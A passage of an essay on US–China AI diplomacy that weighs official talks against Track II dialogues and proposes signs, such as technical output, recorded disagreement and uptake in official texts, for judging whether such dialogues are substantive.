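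Official talks can go on for years without producing an agreement, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact's negotiations over troop cuts in Central Europe did from 1973 to 1989. The Nixon administration had wanted those talks partly because they helped it resist senators who were trying to bring American soldiers home, since it could argue that a unilateral cut would give up a bargaining position. After Soviet policy changed, a new negotiation produced a treaty in 1990, in less than two years.

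Washington and Beijing have their own reasons to talk about AI without acting. A dialogue gives them something to announce at a summit. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that in October the two sides were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing also values the talks for reasons other than AI. Its foreign ministry spokesman described the dialogue as part of building a stable relationship with Washington based on respect and equality.

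Acting would be harder for both governments. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Beijing objects to measures that might stop it catching up. Axios points out that neither government can easily call for restraint in AI hacking while both are testing models for use in attacks, possibly on each other.

Delay may appeal to both Washington and Beijing if each expects better terms next year, Washington because it thinks its lead will grow and Beijing because it thinks it will close the gap. They can't both be right, but as long as both believe it, a friendly dialogue that decides nothing suits them both.

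If anything is standing in for serious negotiation on AI at the end of 2026, it is more likely to be the official talks than the unofficial ones. Before May 2026, a president in either country who wanted to appear active on AI could point only to other people's meetings. Now he has an official dialogue, an incident channel and a promise of minimum guardrails, all of which make better cover than a private seminar he is supposed to know nothing about.

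## How to tell a substantive dialogue from a performance

Talks, official or not, provide cover only while outsiders can't tell an empty meeting from a useful one. Unofficial dialogues are especially hard to judge because their best results may stay private, there is no record of a crisis that never happened, and the people who report on them are usually the people who ran them. Peter Jones, a former Canadian arms control negotiator who now organises and studies such meetings, asks in the University of Ottawa's *Unofficial diplomacy* how to "gauge the success of what is typically a long-term, hidden process". Stephen Del Rosso of the Carnegie Corporation, a grant-making foundation, calls the practice "impervious to standard metrics of program evaluation" in an endorsement of Jones's book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*.

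Even in a well-documented case, it can be impossible to tell whether a dialogue influenced policy. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a guide for donors, describes a trip Henry Kissinger made to Prague in 1967 through his contacts at the Pugwash Conferences. A Czech with links to intelligence surprised him by saying that Moscow feared a rapprochement between China and the United States. Kissinger became national security adviser two years later and went on to help arrange that rapprochement. Pugwash may have given him the idea. But as the guide notes, the opportunity might have been obvious to anyone in his job by then, since Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border.

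Founders Pledge has an interest in the answer, because it gave $100,000 to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and recommends funding the scientists' dialogues. But it warns that self-promotion makes some claims of success hard to evaluate. It also gives little weight to one of the few quantitative estimates, by the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, who found official mediation about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts supported it. Unofficial mediators may prefer conflicts in which both sides are ready to talk.

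### What researchers have measured

Most research on Track II comes from conflict resolution, as *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2013) points out, so it deals more with wars and borders than with technology. Researchers ask whether participants change, whether their ideas reach officials and whether the contacts last.

Dalia Dassa Kaye compared security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia in *Talking to the Enemy*, a 2007 study for RAND, an American research organisation. She describes three stages: "socialisation", in which a small elite learns new ways of thinking about security; "filtering", in which those ideas spread to parliaments, the media and the public; and "policy adjustment", in which governments act on them. About 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, attended Middle Eastern dialogues in the 1990s, and a fair number came away with a common vocabulary. Filtering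 was often the weakest stage, and a few participants left with a worse opinion of the other side.

The South Asian dialogues did better. India and Pakistan now notify each other of ballistic missile tests, an idea that unofficial groups had discussed first. Kaye also mentions a Pakistani general who took part in several dialogues and later became ambassador to Washington. Participants like him sometimes carry ideas into government, one of the routes that Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) describes.

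*Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) examines how organisers try to turn dialogue into change at home. Çuhadar and Dayton listed 79 projects that brought Israelis and Palestinians together between 1992 and 2004, and questioned 39 practitioners. The favourite method was to invite influential people, yet most practitioners had only a vague idea of how those guests would change anything at home, and most showed little interest in how officials make decisions. They held firm but untested beliefs about what works. One thought that only elite guests mattered, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third wanted journalists.

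Çuhadar had already looked more closely at four projects, on water and on Jerusalem, in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (2009). She found only one case where unofficial work affected the outcome of a negotiation. In that case, the organisers had passed on their ideas effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and the politicians were willing to act. An organiser controls only the first of those conditions, so judging a dialogue purely by whether policy changed would penalise good organisers whose governments weren't receptive. It makes sense to look at the work itself as well.

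### Signs to look for

No single sign settles the matter, and a determined organiser could fake most of them, though some would take much more effort than others.

**A serious group should eventually produce specific technical output** that a negotiator or engineer can use, such as a test, a list of reportable incidents or a definition with a number in it. For example, the American half of the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary calls a risk catastrophic if the event would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or leave at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. That definition is specific enough for an official to dispute. Outsiders can also check whether such work is new, which matters because a group can easily fake it by compiling existing material. Many entries in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) quote Pentagon documents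 that anyone could have collected without meeting a Chinese expert, but the entry on "loss of control" cites nothing and appears to be the American team's own.

Published disagreement is one sign of a substantive dialogue, because experts from rival countries who agree on everything have probably avoided the hard subjects. It can take the form of dissenting notes or signed replies. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson sets out several ways to decide which military AI dangers the United States and China should tackle first, and sees no reason to expect one to work better than the others. Named members of both delegations reply to her. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks it may be most practical to start with the systems closest to deployment, but warns that an immature technology could advance quickly while attention is elsewhere. He adds that in many weapons nominally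 under human control, the person has little real chance to intervene, a point neither military would welcome. Organisers could still stage a mild disagreement over methods while avoiding Taiwan and chip controls.

**Positions that change between meetings are a sign of a substantive dialogue.** Readers can compare a group's statements from year to year, though they also need to check whether the members changed. A delegation can fake movement by opening with an extreme demand and then retreating to what it wanted all along. Real changes can also be toward distrust. An American participant who becomes more suspicious after three rounds may have learned something true, which Founders Pledge also counts as valuable information.

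**Participants with both expertise and access.** Anyone can look up the careers of named guests, but people in the room can also see whether the others listen to an eminent safety scientist or ignore her. A famous guest list is among the easiest of these signs to obtain, since an organiser who has a good venue and one Turing Award winner can attract other famous people. Few practitioners could tell Çuhadar and Dayton what their guests were supposed to do next, so a list of names should count for little without a plan for what those people will do after the meeting.

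Follow-up work between meetings, such as drafts, working groups and new versions, suggests that a dialogue is substantive. In Munich in February 2025, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Both teams published their definitions within about five weeks. Comparing a new paper with the previous year's would show whether a group had changed only the date.

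The hardest sign to fake is a participant's institution keeping a commitment that requires a sacrifice. A company might delay a product because it failed a test that the dialogue recommended, or a university might pay for a laboratory that its president had promised. Outsiders can compare the promise with the conduct if somebody published the promise. Easy promises are less informative, because participants can pledge what their employers already intended to do. This may explain some of the safety commitments by Chinese companies.

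**Uptake in official texts.** Organisers are tempted to claim ideas that officials already had, so the conditions to check are priority (the dialogue raised the idea first), contact (the idea had a route to officials) and match (the official text resembles the proposal). But a researcher who looks only at the final text can miss a dialogue's influence on the negotiations. During the nuclear test ban talks, Pugwash participants proposed sealed "black box" detectors that could tell earthquakes from explosions without foreign inspectors. Two senior American officials credited the proposal with a breakthrough. Nobody ended up using the boxes, but according to Founders Pledge they helped to move deadlocked talks towards the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

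**Willingness to stop.** An organiser who can't say what would count as failure probably isn't checking for it. Sheehan gives an example for AI talks with Beijing, saying Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to offer safety measures in exchange for looser chip controls. Organisers of unofficial dialogues seldom publish a similar condition. Ryan Hass said on the Brookings podcast that fruitless meetings can precede a sudden gain. He may well be right, but the same argument could excuse any number of fruitless meetings. An organiser could also announce a review and never close anything, so the best evidence of willingness to stop is having ended a dialogue or dropped a failed line of work.

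### Three cases

The official meeting in Geneva is a useful comparison because its participants had the authority that the others lack.

| Sign | Brookings–Tsinghua | Scientists' dialogues (IDAIS) | Official talks, Geneva 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific technical output | Yes: parallel glossaries and proposals on military AI | Some: red lines and early-warning thresholds, but no finished tests | None public |
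| Recorded disagreement | Yes: separate definitions and signed replies | None in the joint statements | Yes, but only in later accounts |
| Changed positions | Unknown | Yes, on cyberattacks; cause unknown | Unknown; there was only one meeting |
| Expertise and access | Strong on security policy; current access in Washington unknown | Strong on science; good access in China, unclear in Washington | Official authority; accounts of technical expertise conflict |
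| Follow-up work | Yes: new terms in 2025 and 2026 | Partial: statements build on one another, but no verification method had followed by April 2026 | No second meeting |
| Commitments kept at home | Unknown; no public promises to check | Little sign of it | Unknown |
| Uptake in official texts | Possible, in the 2024 nuclear statement; cause unproven | Probable, in one Chinese association's founding document | Unknown |
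| Willingness to stop | Unknown | Unknown | No stated rule; the talks lapsed |

Brookings and Tsinghua have left the best public record. In April 2024 Brookings wrote that the dialogue had shown that experts could "narrow differences and puncture myths". It listed shared understandings, including that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But it did not describe what either team had believed in 2019, so readers can't tell whether five years of argument brought them together or they discovered early on that they already agreed. Discovering existing agreement would be useful too, but it wouldn't show that the dialogue changed minds.

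Each team deliberately wrote its own definitions for the glossary, but China Daily, reporting remarks by Colin Kahl, calls it a shared glossary that provides "a common framework". Dong Ting of Tsinghua said at the same event that the point was "understanding why we define things differently". Her description is more modest than the newspaper's and more convincing, because the published documents match it.

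The scientists' dialogues do worse at showing disagreement, partly because they produce joint statements. A joint statement has no place for dissent, so anyone who objects to a sentence must persuade everybody else, give in or refuse to sign, and readers never learn which sentences were disputed. The group's position on cyberattacks did change, from a flat prohibition in Beijing in 2024 to controlled access in London in 2026, but AI models became far better at hacking in between, which may have changed the scientists' minds more than their conversations did.

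The Geneva meeting had plenty of official participants. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* names four Chinese agencies that supported the foreign ministry, among them the internet regulator and the science ministry. Two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have since judged the meeting very differently. Hass called it "shambolic". Sun, writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), calls it "a cautious but meaningful step" that made AI a standing item in official dialogue. That item then disappeared for two years, so the record fits Hass's description better. Such a sharp disagreement between two well-informed members of the same dialogue about a government meeting suggests that an organiser's own verdict on a private one deserves little weight.

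Adding up the good marks in each column would be misleading. Geneva does worst on most rows, but only its delegates could have committed a government to anything. The signs show whether people did serious work and whether it led to anything, but not how important the problem was. The many unknowns shouldn't count as failures either, since several exist because the dialogues were private.

### What confidentiality protects and hides

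Participants have good reasons to keep conversations private. People who spoke to Founders Pledge said that Chinese delegates often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and talk more frankly in the breaks or over drinks. A published transcript of the formal sessions would therefore miss the franker conversations, and recording those conversations would stop people from speaking frankly. A Chinese scientist who admits to a failed safety test also takes a greater risk than the American listening to her.

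An organiser can claim that the valuable work happened in private conversations even if the guests read statements to each other all day and made small talk all evening. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000 and argues that comfortable surroundings may attract senior people and help them talk. This is plausible, but an organiser could give the same justification for an expensive session that achieved nothing. Outsiders therefore need other evidence that the valuable work happened.

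Asking whom a secret protects helps distinguish a substantive dialogue from a performance. Hiding the name of a participant who criticised her own government protects her, while hiding the meeting's purpose or funder mostly protects the organiser. Dawn's *Track-two diplomacy* argues that organisers should be "scrupulously open and honest" about their funding, which they can be without quoting any participant.

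### Reporting that keeps confidences

The simplest improvement would be to write down the goals before the meeting. Çuhadar and Dayton recommend that organisers map out in advance how they expect a project to lead to change. In Munich the two teams proposed 20 terms and defined nine. Outsiders can't judge whether nine was a good result because neither team had published a target. An organiser who finds public goals too sensitive could leave them with an outsider and release them a year later with the results. Organisers might choose easy goals, but readers could at least see that they were easy.

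Organisers could also privately ask every participant the same few questions before and after a meeting, such as whether their government would accept inspections of training records and how likely the other side is to cheat. They could then publish the combined answers without names. Twenty guests would be too few to support firm statistical conclusions, and in a delegation of five a careful reader might guess who had changed their mind, so organisers should combine several rounds before publishing. The answers would still provide the baseline that the Brookings record lacks. The published results should count participants who became more pessimistic as well as those who became more hopeful.

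Independent reviewers could go further. Each side could nominate one person who has never attended the dialogue and doesn't hope to run the next one. These reviewers would read the agendas and drafts, interview participants, and ask officials which briefings they remembered and whether they had used them. Çuhadar and Dayton suggest some good questions, including what prevented the dialogue from having an effect and whether it had any unplanned effects. The reviewers would publish two or three pages, with no names or quotations. Five percent of a session's usual cost, or $5,000 to $15,000, would pay for some careful reading and a number of interviews.

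The review would be weakest on the Chinese side. Chinese participants may not speak freely to a reviewer, and a security agency could find the reviewer's notes. Chinese officials may refuse to be interviewed. A review based mostly on American answers would still be useful if the reviewer disclosed this limitation, because outsiders know surprisingly little about the American side either.

Delayed publication suits material that is sensitive only for a while. An organiser could release the agenda after one year and a summary of the arguments after three. Fixing these dates before the meeting would prevent the organiser from withholding the record because it was embarrassing. After three years, much of the technical discussion would be obsolete and therefore less sensitive, but the summary would still show whether the group had noticed a danger early or only discussed what everybody already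 knew. Names might need to stay secret for much longer, given the legal risks to Chinese participants.

Few organisers will volunteer for all this, particularly those competing for the same grants, but their funders could insist on it. Dawn warns organisers against accepting money from funders who impose conditions, and a donor who demanded a particular conclusion about chip controls would ruin a dialogue. Funders can ask for written goals and an honest account of what resulted without dictating what a dialogue concludes. A foundation that supports several dialogues could ask the same of each, including how its organisers would recognise that it was time to stop.
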